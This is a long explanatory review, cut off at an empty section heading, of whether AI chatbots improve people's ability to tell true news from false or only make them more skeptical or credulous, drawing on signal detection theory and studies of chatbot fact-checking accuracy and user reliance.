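# Do AI assistants improve users' truth discernment or only shift their credulity?

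## What it means to judge truth better rather than to believe less or more

People increasingly ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether a headline, a rumour about a vaccine or a figure in a politician's speech is true. Psychologists who study how people judge such claims distinguish truth discernment from response bias. Truth discernment is the ability to judge true claims as true more often than false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, regardless of whether they are. A more credulous person accepts more claims of every kind, and a more skeptical person accepts fewer. An assistant could change a user's discernment or response bias, and the two changes are easy to confuse.

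Suppose a user reads twenty false headlines and believes eight. Some weeks later, with a chatbot open in another window, the same user reads twenty new false headlines and believes three. The user may have become better at telling true headlines from false ones. The user may instead have grown suspicious of headlines in general, and would now reject true ones too. Or the user may be deferring to the chatbot, in which case the gain comes from the chatbot and disappears when it is wrong or unavailable. We can't distinguish these explanations by measuring only belief in false headlines.

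Testing people on true headlines as well as false ones does much to separate discernment from skepticism. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, because a study with only false items cannot distinguish a person who spots falsehoods from one who distrusts all news. They also argue that general distrust is itself harmful. True news is far more common than false news, so most of what a blanket skeptic rejects is true, and someone who refuses to believe that a vaccine works often ends up believing that it doesn't.

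### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating ability from bias in people's answers to both true and false items. Green and Swets set it out in 1966 for research on perception, such as hearing a faint tone against static, and psychologists later applied it to memory and other yes-or-no judgements. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argued for applying it to judgements of news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*.

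In this theory, every claim seems more or less plausible to a reader. True claims seem more plausible on average, but a dull falsehood can seem more plausible than a startling truth. Plotted by plausibility, true and false claims form two overlapping bell curves, so no rule based on plausibility alone will sort every claim correctly. The reader can still pick a cut-off and call everything above it true and everything below it false.

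Two proportions then describe the reader's answers. The hit rate (H) is the share of true claims the reader judges true, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of false claims the reader judges true. (The share of true claims the reader wrongly rejects is just 1 − H, and the share of false claims the reader rightly rejects is 1 − F, so nothing is lost by keeping only two numbers.) From H and F come a measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", and a measure of response bias, the criterion c:

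d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 69% about 0.5, 84% about 1, and 31% about −0.5.

The formulas follow from placing zero halfway between the two curves, so that the average true claim sits at d′/2 and the average false claim at −d′/2. If the cut-off is at c, the share of true claims above it satisfies z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of false claims above it satisfies z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, the distance between the curves, and adding them gives −2c, from which we get the cut-off. A positive c indicates skepticism, because the reader demands more plausibility than the neutral midpoint, and a negative c indicates credulity. A reader who accepts 99% of claims, whether true or false, has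 a c of −2.33 and a d′ of zero.

The separation is clean only if the two curves are equally wide, as the usual formulas assume. If false claims vary more in plausibility than true ones do, d′ changes somewhat when the cut-off moves, and researchers need a variant of the theory with other indices. Perfect scores are also a problem, because d′ is infinite for someone who accepts every true claim and no false one. A common correction, which Batailler and colleagues describe, replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items used to calculate that rate. With twenty true and twenty false items, the highest possible d′ is then about 3.9.

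Now consider a person with a d′ of 1, which is moderate ability, and let only the cut-off move.

| Criterion c | True claims believed (H) | False claims believed (F) | H − F, in points | Correct answers if half of all claims are true | Correct answers if nine in ten are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84% | 50% | 34 | 67% | 81% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 38 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 34 | 67% | 53% |
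| 1 | 31% | 7% | 24 | 62% | 37% |

As c goes from 0 to 1, belief in false claims drops from 31% to 7%, but belief in true claims also drops, by 38 points. Because d′ is 1 in every row, the person has not become any better at telling true from false. A study that showed people only false claims would miss this and make the change look like a large improvement. Skepticism does more harm where most claims are true. If nine claims in ten are true, the skeptic in the bottom row judges 37% of all claims correctly, while the mildly credulous person in the top row judges 81% correctly.

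### The difference score and its flaw

Many experiments on misinformation report the difference score, which is mean belief in true claims minus mean belief in false claims, rather than d′ or c. For yes-or-no answers, this score is H − F. A general shift toward doubt or belief doesn't fully cancel out in the subtraction. In the table, the score falls from 38 points at c = 0 to 34 at c = 0.5 and 24 at c = 1, all at the same sensitivity.

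The difference score peaks when the cut-off sits at the midpoint, so any shift toward the midpoint raises the score. If a chatbot only makes a skeptic less skeptical, moving them from c = 1 to c = 0, the score rises by 14 points, and a researcher who looked at nothing else would credit the chatbot with teaching discernment. Yet the person's belief in false claims more than quadruples. The score also rises when a very credulous person becomes more doubtful of true and false claims alike.

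Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024) show in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that the problem gets worse when people answer on a scale. Higham once had to re-mark student essays after moving from Canada, where the average mark was about 70%, to Britain, where about 62% is typical. The marks went down, although Higham's opinion of each essay stayed the same. People who rate headlines from 1 to 7 can likewise change which number they give for the same impression.

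To measure the effect, Higham and colleagues modelled raters with equal ability to tell true news from false, setting the curves for the two kinds of news one standard deviation apart (the same d′ of 1 as in the table). A seven-point scale has six cut-offs, one between each pair of neighbouring ratings. When the cut-offs are spread widely, so that the rater uses the whole scale, true news averages 4.50 and false news 3.50, a difference score of 1.00. For a rater who leans toward low numbers, the averages are 2.75 and 1.56, a difference of 1.18. For a rater who gives mostly 1s and 7s, with no lean either way, they are 5.09 and 2.91. That difference is 2.18, more than double the first rater's, although the two raters have the same ability.

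A mean rating on a scale from 1 to 7 equals 1 plus the sum of the shares of items above each of the six cut-offs. The difference score is therefore the sum of six H − F gaps. Each gap is largest, at 38 percentage points, when its cut-off lies at the midpoint between the curves, and shrinks as the cut-off moves away. The six gaps can add up to almost 2.3 if the cut-offs are bunched around the midpoint, but to no more than 1 if they are spaced a full standard deviation apart.

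With yes-or-no answers, moving the cut-off changes H and F in the same direction, so if users believe more true claims and fewer false ones, their sensitivity must have improved. That inference fails with mean ratings. The rater who uses the ends of the scale gives true news a higher average rating and false news a lower one than the rater who uses the whole scale, even though their discernment is the same. In an experiment, a chatbot could produce this pattern just by giving confident answers that lead users to choose the ends of the scale more often.

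There is still a good case for keeping the difference score. In Guay and colleagues' view, the goal is for people to hold beliefs that are as accurate as possible, and the score tracks that goal closely. When half the claims are true, the share of correct yes-or-no answers equals 50% plus half the difference score. The skeptic who moves from c = 1 to c = 0 goes from 62% to 69% correct. Someone who cares about what people end up believing has reason to welcome that gain, even if no skill has improved. The score also requires no assumption about the shape of any curve, and readers can calculate it from published averages.

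Guay and colleagues acknowledge that the score involves a value judgement because it treats believing one true item as exactly as good as believing one false item is bad. They suggest that researchers who disagree should choose other weights before running the study, for instance by giving true items more weight because true news is more common. They also ask researchers to examine true and false items separately after calculating the difference score. This would reveal whether a chatbot raised belief in both kinds of claim, which covers many of the cases that worry Higham and colleagues, but it would not detect a change in how people use the ends of the scale.

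The disagreement is partly about which question is being asked. The difference score is a reasonable measure of whether people hold more accurate beliefs about this particular mix of claims, but a poor measure of whether they have become better at telling true from false, which is what "discernment" usually means.

For ratings on a scale, Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 50%, perfect sorting gives 100%, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 76%. To draw the curve, a researcher plots the share of true items rated 7 against the share of false items rated 7, then repeats this for items rated 6 or higher, and so on down the scale. More skepticism moves the points along the curve, while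 better discernment bends the whole curve away from the diagonal. Across the three modelled raters, the AUC varied by only 0.019, while the difference score varied by 1.183.

The advantage requires graded ratings. Yes-or-no answers yield a single point, and the area under straight lines drawn through it is ½ + ½(H − F), which is the difference score rescaled. For such answers, d′ is the better choice.

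The two measures can lead to different conclusions in real data too. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a briefing on persuasion tactics common in false claims. The AUC was 80% with the briefing and 76% without it. The difference score was also 0.23 points higher with the briefing, on a seven-point scale, but this increase was well short of statistical significance. The AUC result is weak evidence, because the AUC was a secondary measure and the increase was only narrowly significant (p = .047).

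### How people judge news without help

What an assistant can improve depends on how well people judge truth on their own. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence, pooling 303 results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. It includes only groups that had received no intervention. In every experiment, people rated the accuracy of real true headlines and of false ones, the latter mostly from fact-checking websites.

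People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions, and 298 of the 303 results were in that direction. Most articles reported only average ratings, so Pfänder and Altay had to use the difference score despite its faults. They had individual participants' ratings for 22 of the articles, and the main findings held when they analyzed those data using d′ and c. About 80% of the 42,074 people in this subset rated true news as more accurate than false news on average.

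Pfänder and Altay also measured which way people err, which can't be determined from discernment alone. Suppose people in one study accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news, while people in another accept 80% and 50%. Discernment, the difference between the two rates, is 30 points in both studies, but the first group errs mostly by doubting true news and the second mostly by believing false news. Pfänder and Altay therefore calculated how far the average rating of true news fell short of the ideal and subtracted the corresponding error for false news. They found a lean toward skepticism of 0.32 standard deviations, a small effect. It was less uniform than discernment, appearing in 203 of 303 results and in 59% of individuals.

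If this holds generally, the typical chatbot user already doubts true news slightly too much. An assistant that lowered belief in false headlines by making users more doubtful in general would worsen that problem. Making users somewhat more trusting of everything would raise the difference score without improving sensitivity.

The lean toward skepticism is much less secure than the finding on discernment, because it depends on which headlines researchers pick. Falsehoods that fact-checkers choose to write about may be easier to spot than the average dubious story. Three papers in the collection avoided this problem by taking headlines from news outlets as they appeared and having them checked soon after publication. These papers, all from the United States, found lower discernment than the others and a lean toward credulity rather than skepticism. Asking people to rate accuracy may also make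 them more careful than they are when scrolling a feed.

Estimates of ability also vary with the material. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding How We Interpret and Share Misinformation*, Bertram Gawronski, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, puts typical performance at about 75% correct, which would be a d′ of about 1.35 for someone with no bias. Performance was lower in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* by Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), a team that included Gawronski. When 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines, half of them true, they believed 46% of the true ones and 28% of the false ones, and so were right 59% of the time. The average d′ was 0.52 and the average c was 0.38, so these participants were weak at telling true headlines from false ones and also skeptical. In a companion study on claims about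 COVID-19 vaccines, participants, mostly from Britain, believed 66% of true claims and 24% of false ones, or 71% correct.

For political headlines, d′ and a single c leave out myside bias, a tendency to accept claims that suit one's own views more readily than claims that do not. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, argue that people can fall for false claims because of this bias, low truth sensitivity, or a low overall threshold for accepting claims (their term for the criterion). They measure myside bias as the c for uncongenial claims minus the c for congenial ones. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) keep the same three factors in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, their review of the research built on this account.

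The numbers from the table show how myside bias works. Let a person have a d′ of 1 for every kind of political claim, but a c of −0.5 for claims that flatter their party and 0.5 for claims that embarrass it. This person believes 84% of true and 50% of false congenial claims, and 50% of true and 16% of false uncongenial ones. The difference score is 34 points on both sides, so a researcher who compared discernment for the two kinds of claim would find no bias at all. The average c is zero, so there is no general skepticism or credulity to see either. The person's myside bias is nevertheless a full standard deviation. (It also leaks into the other measures. If the researcher pools all the claims and computes one d′, it comes out at about 0.88, and curing the bias would raise it to 1 with no change in the person's ability on either side.)

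Real data look much like this. Pfänder and Altay found no significant effect of political slant on discernment, but skepticism was 0.78 standard deviations higher for news that went against a participant's politics than for news that agreed with it. They found no clear bias for agreeable news, which suggests that people err more by rejecting true news they dislike than by believing false news they like. In Hubeny and colleagues' political study, the average myside bias among Democrats and Republicans was 0.66.

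Why people do this is unsettled. On one account, they protect beliefs they cherish. On another, they treat a claim as less likely when it conflicts with what they already believe, which any reasoner with strong prior beliefs would do and which need not be a fault. Hubeny and colleagues tested personality traits that each account would link to myside bias, such as self-esteem, narcissism and openness, and found no association that was robust across both the political and the vaccine study. In the political study, more open people showed more myside bias, although the researchers had expected less based on the prior-belief account.

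Gawronski and colleagues stress that the three factors can vary separately, and one of their examples shows that more caution does not always mean more accuracy. When Americans judged whether political claims were true, they told true from false quite well. When they decided whether to share the same sort of claims, they were choosier overall, but their sensitivity was no better than chance, meaning they were as ready to share false claims as true ones.

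Hubeny and colleagues found that people's sensitivity (d′), acceptance threshold (c) and myside bias on half of the political headlines each predicted how many false headlines they believed in the other half. The acceptance threshold had the largest coefficient in every version of the analysis, for both congenial and uncongenial headlines. For congenial ones it was −0.67 or −0.49, depending on which half served as the predictor, against −0.27 or −0.14 for sensitivity. Part of that gap is probably an artefact, because the estimates of sensitivity were noisier (a reliability of .68 against .91) and noise weakens a predictor. The comparison is also between different people, so it shows little about what happens when one person changes. Even so, if a general readiness to believe things explains so much of who believes false headlines, a drop in false belief after using a chatbot is weak evidence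 of better discernment.

### Aided judgement, and trust in the assistant

Signal detection theory separates discernment from skepticism, but it is much less useful for identifying deference, in which the user repeats the assistant's verdicts. Suppose an assistant labels 90% of true claims and 10% of false claims as true. A user who starts with a d′ of 1 and then copies every verdict will have an H of 90%, an F of 10% and a d′ of about 2.6. A user who starts at the same level and follows the assistant on a random half of the claims will reach about 1.65. Both users discern truth better than before by every measure in this literature, including both d′ and AUC. If the assistant is unavailable the next day, both return to a d′ of 1.

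Aided judgement (what people conclude with the assistant's answer at hand) therefore needs separating from unaided judgement (what they conclude without it). A gain in aided judgement is useful in the way a calculator is, for as long as the tool is accurate and people use it. Unaided judgement can improve because the user remembers what the assistant answered about a particular claim. It can also improve through transfer, where the user gets better at judging new claims that the assistant never discussed, and only transfer would show that the user has learned a skill.

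Users can also be credulous toward claims, believing too many headlines, or toward the assistant, believing too many of its verdicts, and a user can be high in one and low in the other. If a very cautious assistant labels only 31% of true claims and 7% of false ones as true, a user who trusts it completely will have a c of 1 and look like a strong skeptic about the news. If the assistant approved nearly everything, the same trust would make the user look gullible about the news.

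To avoid being misled, a user needs advice discrimination, which means following the assistant when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A user who weighs the assistant's answers well and a user who copies them respond differently only to claims the assistant gets wrong.

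## How accurate the assistants are, and how users take on their errors

Signal detection theory applies to an assistant that tells people whether claims are true, just as it applies to a person judging them. Let h be the share of true claims that the assistant calls true, and f the share of false claims that it calls true. The usual formulas give the assistant's d′ and criterion from h and f. If one assistant errs by endorsing false rumours and another by dismissing true reports, their users will take on different errors, even if both assistants give the same number of wrong answers.

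### Chatbots compared with people

*Misinformation Detection by AI Chatbots and Humans* provides the most direct comparison, with two preregistered studies of 15 major chatbots and 2,461 people. One study used true and false political claims, and the other used true and false claims about vaccines. The researchers measured truth discernment, acceptance threshold and slant bias, the same three factors that Hubeny and colleagues measured in people.

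Slant bias, like myside bias, is a difference in c between two sides, so measuring it requires a balanced set of claims. Hubeny and colleagues' vaccine study used 20 statements of each type: true pro-vaccine, true anti-vaccine, false pro-vaccine and false anti-vaccine.

On both topics, the chatbots told true claims from false ones much more accurately than either Democrats or Republicans did, and more accurately than people who liked vaccines, disliked them or had no strong view. The chatbots also beat the "wisdom of crowds", which pools many people's judgements and comes close to the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. But many of the chatbots had biases about as large as the human participants'. Some tended to accept or reject claims regardless of truth, and some favoured claims with a particular slant. The 15 chatbots varied widely in accuracy and in both kinds of bias.

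A chatbot can be far better than its users at telling true claims from false ones and still be as biased as they are toward belief or doubt. This bias varies between chatbots, which limits what we can learn from an experiment with only one, since another with similar accuracy might push users the other way.

### Accuracy tests that count different errors

Most accuracy tests don't report d′ or c, and some leave out the true claims needed to calculate them.

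DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, did include true claims. They gave 15 models claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that rates statements on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". PolitiFact had rated about a quarter of the 6,137 claims in the main comparison "True" or "Mostly true". The main score was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each of the six labels, an F1 score combines the share of claims with that label that the model identified and the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct. Macro F1 is the average of these six scores.

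Without web search or supplied evidence, no model scored above 0.4. GPT-4o chose the right label for 27% of claims, while a program that always answered "False" would have been right on 31%. Models with built-in reasoning did only slightly better than those without. Web search raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.76, but it didn't help Google's Gemini models, which almost never cited a page. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90 without web search, and most other models scored above 0.8.

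That last result is less impressive than it looks, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of claims, the six summaries supplied included the right one, so a model mostly had to find it and copy the label. GPT-4o with web search had similar help, linking to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The study therefore shows how well models from 2024 and early 2025 handled claims that a professional had already checked, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a new rumour.

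The low scores without evidence are also hard to translate into sensitivity. On a six-label scale, calling a "False" claim "Pants on Fire" counts as an error just as calling it "True" does, so a model could score poorly and still separate truth from falsehood fairly well. Macro F1 also doesn't show the direction of the errors. The weakest model, the small Llama 3.2 3B, leaned strongly toward skepticism. It labelled roughly 70% of all claims "Mostly false" and recognised almost none of the 639 claims rated "True". The best combination, GPT-4o with both search and summaries, found 95% of the "True" claims and 98% of the "False" ones. It did badly only on "Pants on Fire" claims (64%), and those errors hardly matter to someone who just wants to know whether a claim is true.

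A more recent test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, used only false claims. The American broadcaster ran it with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In July 2026 they put 30 questions to the six most used chatbots in the United States. The questions covered 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, each asked about once neutrally and once as if it were true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot corrected the premise.

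The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all sound. Meta AI failed on one question because it attributed a fabricated report to the French magazine *Le Point*, although it warned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

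Without true stories that sounded just as strange, however, the test is informative only about f on difficult material and leaves h unknown.

The same gap makes changes over time hard to interpret. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots spread false information twice as often in a NewsGuard audit as they had a year earlier. During that year, AI companies had given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Axios noted that both changes also made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts. The chatbots may have become worse at telling true claims from false ones, or they may have become more willing to answer, which also produced more correct answers to other questions.

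*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 test in which six chatbots were asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in same-day BBC reports, in six languages. Four of the six were right more than 90% of the time. Accuracy dropped by about 16 points on average when the chatbots had to answer without options. The test used questions rather than claims to accept or reject, so it yields neither h nor f. The researchers also wrote versions of the questions that contained a subtle false premise. Models that had scored 88–96% on sound questions scored 19–70% on these, and the most vulnerable one answered as if the made-up fact were true 64% of the time.

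A chatbot's effective threshold may therefore depend on how the user asks. Someone who already believes a false story is presumably more likely to ask why it happened than whether it did, and so to get an answer that assumes it is true. Tests that give the chatbot only bare claims would not detect this effect.

### What happens when users adopt the verdicts

A simple model shows how an assistant's errors carry over to its users. Suppose a user adopts the assistant's verdict on a share r of claims, chosen at random, and relies on their own judgement for the rest. The user's new rates are then weighted averages:

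H′ = (1 − r)H + r·h

F′ = (1 − r)F + r·f

In this example, the user starts with H = 69% and F = 31%, which gives a d′ of 1 and no bias, and r is one half. The table compares a fairly balanced assistant (h = 80%, f = 10%) with a very cautious one (h = 40%, f = 5%).

| Judge | True claims believed | False claims believed | d′ | c | Correct if half of claims are true | Correct if nine in ten are true |
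|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Balanced assistant alone | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 85% | 81% |
| User with balanced assistant | 74.5% | 20.5% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 77% | 75% |
| Cautious assistant alone | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 68% | 46% |
| User with cautious assistant | 54.5% | 18% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 68% | 57% |

With the balanced assistant, the user's d′ rises by half a point and the criterion c barely moves. The cautious assistant also has a higher d′ than the user (1.4 against 1.0), but the user who copies half its verdicts gains almost no sensitivity, and c rises to 0.4. The user becomes more skeptical of nearly all claims, true or false, which lowers accuracy by 12 points where most claims are true. An experiment with only false claims would wrongly make the cautious assistant look better, because belief in false claims falls by 13 points with the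 cautious assistant and by 10.5 with the balanced one.

Copying the cautious assistant half the time brings no improvement, even though it is the better judge, because the user then applies a lenient cut-off to some claims and a strict one to others, at random. The user may accept a falsehood on one occasion and reject a more plausible truth on the next. This inconsistency lowers sensitivity: if the assistant had the user's own d′ of 1 but a c of 1, copying it half the time would lower the user's d′ to about 0.89. The cautious assistant's extra sensitivity roughly offsets this loss. Even a user who copied three-quarters of its verdicts would reach a d′ of only about 1.1.

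Both kinds of assistant exist. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots built on GPT-5.1 with web search correctly labelled 80–91% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones. These rates are close to the balanced case or better. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that the older GPT-3.5 labelled only 15% of true headlines as true.

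The model makes several assumptions that real users probably violate:

- The user adopts "true" and "false" verdicts equally often, and no more often on hard claims than on easy ones.
- The assistant always gives a clear verdict, when real ones often hedge or decline.
- On the claims where the user doesn't adopt a verdict, their own judgement stays as it was. In practice, a run of "false" verdicts might make someone suspicious of everything else they read.
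- The values of h and f hold for the claims the user actually asks about, which may be harder than the ones in a published test.

The assumption that matters most is that users adopt right and wrong verdicts at the same rate.

### Advice discrimination

To add advice discrimination to the model, let the user adopt right verdicts with probability a and wrong ones with a lower probability b:

H′ = h[a + (1 − a)H] + (1 − h)(1 − b)H

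F′ = f[b + (1 − b)F] + (1 − f)(1 − a)F

The first formula applies to true claims. With probability h the assistant is right, and the user either adopts its verdict or sets it aside and may still believe the claim on their own judgement. With probability 1 − h the assistant is wrong, and the user believes the claim only if they set the verdict aside and judge correctly on their own. The second formula applies the same reasoning to false claims. If a and b both equal r, the formulas reduce to the simpler ones above.

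Users' ability to tell the assistant's right verdicts from its wrong ones makes a large difference. If the user of the cautious assistant adopts 70% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones, H′ is 65%, F′ is 11%, and d′ is about 1.6, higher than either the user or the assistant achieves alone. Some skepticism remains, with c at 0.4.

Advice discrimination can be scored like truth discernment, with the assistant's answers in place of the claims. The score is z of the share of right answers that users follow minus z of the share of wrong answers that they follow. But researchers also need to know what users thought before they saw the advice, because users can score well without using it. Someone with H = 69% and F = 31% who never looked at the assistant's answers would still agree with 69% of the right ones and 31% of the wrong ones, as long as their errors were unrelated to the assistant's.

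He and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for ratings before and after participants used a chatbot. Their 705 American participants rated how much they trusted each of eight political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a live chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. The researchers built one left-leaning and one right-leaning chatbot. Participants in the first study used both, and those in the second chose one. Every answer began with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable".

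| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants showed some resistance when a chatbot endorsed a false headline. Their trust rose at most half as much as it did when a chatbot endorsed a true one. They showed no resistance when a chatbot wrongly debunked a true headline, and their trust fell slightly further than it did after a correct debunking, perhaps because they trusted true headlines more to begin with. If this pattern is general, users adopt an assistant's excessive skepticism more readily than its credulity. Answers of "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both studies. After those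 answers, trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in the first study but rose by 0.19 in the second.

The chatbot's political leaning mattered little. In the first study, a correct "True" verdict on a headline far from the participant's politics raised trust less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. There was no such effect for false headlines.

The evidence on wrong verdicts is weaker than the evidence on right ones. The researchers did not assign errors at random. The chatbots made few mistakes and tended to repeat them on the same headlines, so the averages for wrong verdicts may reflect the quirks of a few stories. The researchers also had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot in between.

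On hard questions, discrimination can be negative, meaning that users accept wrong answers more often than right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. When the chatbot gave neither sources nor an explanation, participants agreed with 67% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones, an advice discrimination score of about −0.33. Participants in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) were also more confident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and they asked follow-up questions 29% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 34% when it was right.

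Kim and colleagues attribute their result to the choice of questions, and they are probably right that it won't hold for questions in general. But it suggests that people catch an assistant's errors mostly by comparing its answers with what they already believe. They will therefore do worst on questions where a wrong answer matches a common misconception, which are also questions they particularly need help with.

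Trust in the assistant is no substitute for the ability to tell when it is right. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when its answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is what we'd expect if trust raises both a and b, the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers. People who resist some of a model's answers don't necessarily resist the wrong ones. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested people detecting lies with a model's help. With a model whose AUC was 0.90, they reached only 0.76, well below what copying it would have achieved. With a nearly useless model, at 0.54, they reached 0.57, which was not significantly better than the model alone.

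### Factuality indicators

Designers have tried to help users tell right answers from wrong ones by adding factuality indicators, such as confidence labels and links to sources. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), several of them from Meta, ran the largest test in *When Should I Trust This?* They showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one exchange about gardening, physics or medication, in which the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and the wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. Depending on their group, participants saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, some other indicator or none.

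People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a right answer would be rated above a wrong one about 55% of the time (the AUC), compared with 50% for guessing. Yet in the same team's survey of 1,000 users, 95% were at least somewhat confident they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy.

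The researchers attached high-confidence and low-confidence indicators to both right and wrong answers, so the indicators carried no information about correctness. High confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being right did, and the increase was similar for right and wrong answers. It made people readier to believe the assistant without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In real use, such labels would help to the extent that they track the assistant's accuracy. The experiment probably understates how well users can judge answers, since each participant saw a single screenshot and couldn't look anything up or ask a second question.

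Explanations can make users worse at catching an assistant's errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked data that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Those who saw explanations written by a language model worked quickly but were less likely to notice errors. Those who saw the relevant passage from the source were about as accurate as people who had the full text, and faster. Unlike the explanation, which was just more AI output, the passage let them check the answer against the source.

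Uncertainty indicators may do more good by prompting people to check answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw an uncertainty estimate for the whole answer reported searching the web in 51% of cases when the model was wrong and 40% when it was right. Checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers when participants saw no estimate or saw uncertainty marked on each word fragment. However, Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more of the right ones.

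## ChatGPT fact checks shown under news headlines

DeVerna and colleagues, whose GPT-3.5 fact checks labelled only 15% of true headlines as true, also measured how those fact checks affected readers. They ran most of the experiment in March 2023, and DeVerna told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the version of the model they used was "now outdated". The experiment is still useful because the researchers randomly assigned people to see the fact checks or not, and because they published the text of every headline and answer, which lets us trace the overall result back to particular verdicts.

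### The experiment

The researchers recruited 2,159 Americans to match the US population on age, gender, race, education and party. Each participant saw the same 40 political headlines, 20 true and 20 false, and half of each kind favoured Democrats. A belief group answered yes or no to whether each headline was true, and a sharing group to whether they would consider sharing it online. The researchers used separate groups because asking people about accuracy can change what they are willing to share.

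Each group had four conditions. Control participants saw only the headlines. In the forced condition, ChatGPT's fact check appeared under every headline. In the optional condition, it appeared only if the participant accepted an offer of help. In the fourth condition, participants saw short fact checks written by people.

To produce the fact checks, the researchers told ChatGPT that they had seen a claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. They asked once per headline, in January 2023, and used whatever answer it gave. Participants read each answer as a paragraph with no label. Three of the researchers later sorted the answers into "True", "Unsure" and "False" for the analysis.

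### Discernment did not improve

The forced AI checks lowered the difference score for belief by 4.5 percentage points compared with the control group. That change was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −10.0 to +0.9, so a gain of more than about a point is unlikely. The optional checks lowered the score by 0.3 points, and the human fact checks raised it by 18.1 points.

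The paper reports difference scores rather than d′ or c. The values in the next table are estimates derived from the paper's regression model, not figures published by DeVerna and colleagues. They assume a participant of average age (about 48) and education, and apply the published raw differences for the human checks.

| Condition | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
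| No fact check | 69% | 30% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Forced AI check | 68% | 33% | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Optional AI check | 69% | 30% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Human fact check | 85% | 28% | 1.6 | −0.2 |

In these estimates, the model's age coefficient is an effect per year. The supplement describes it as an effect per decade, but the model would then predict that people believed more than 100% of true headlines after human fact checks. The percentages could all be two or three points too high or too low, which would hardly affect the comparison between conditions. The d′ values probably understate the typical individual's sensitivity because they pool everyone's answers.

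On these estimates, the forced AI checks changed neither sensitivity (how well participants told true headlines from false ones) nor response bias (how skeptical or credulous they were overall).

By the same method, control participants in the sharing group were willing to share about 47% of true headlines and 38% of false ones, a d′ of only about 0.2. Forced AI checks raised both figures by four or five percentage points and left d′ unchanged. The increase was not significant, but if it is real, it is a shift in bias, with people more willing to share true and false headlines alike.

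### Which verdicts did the damage

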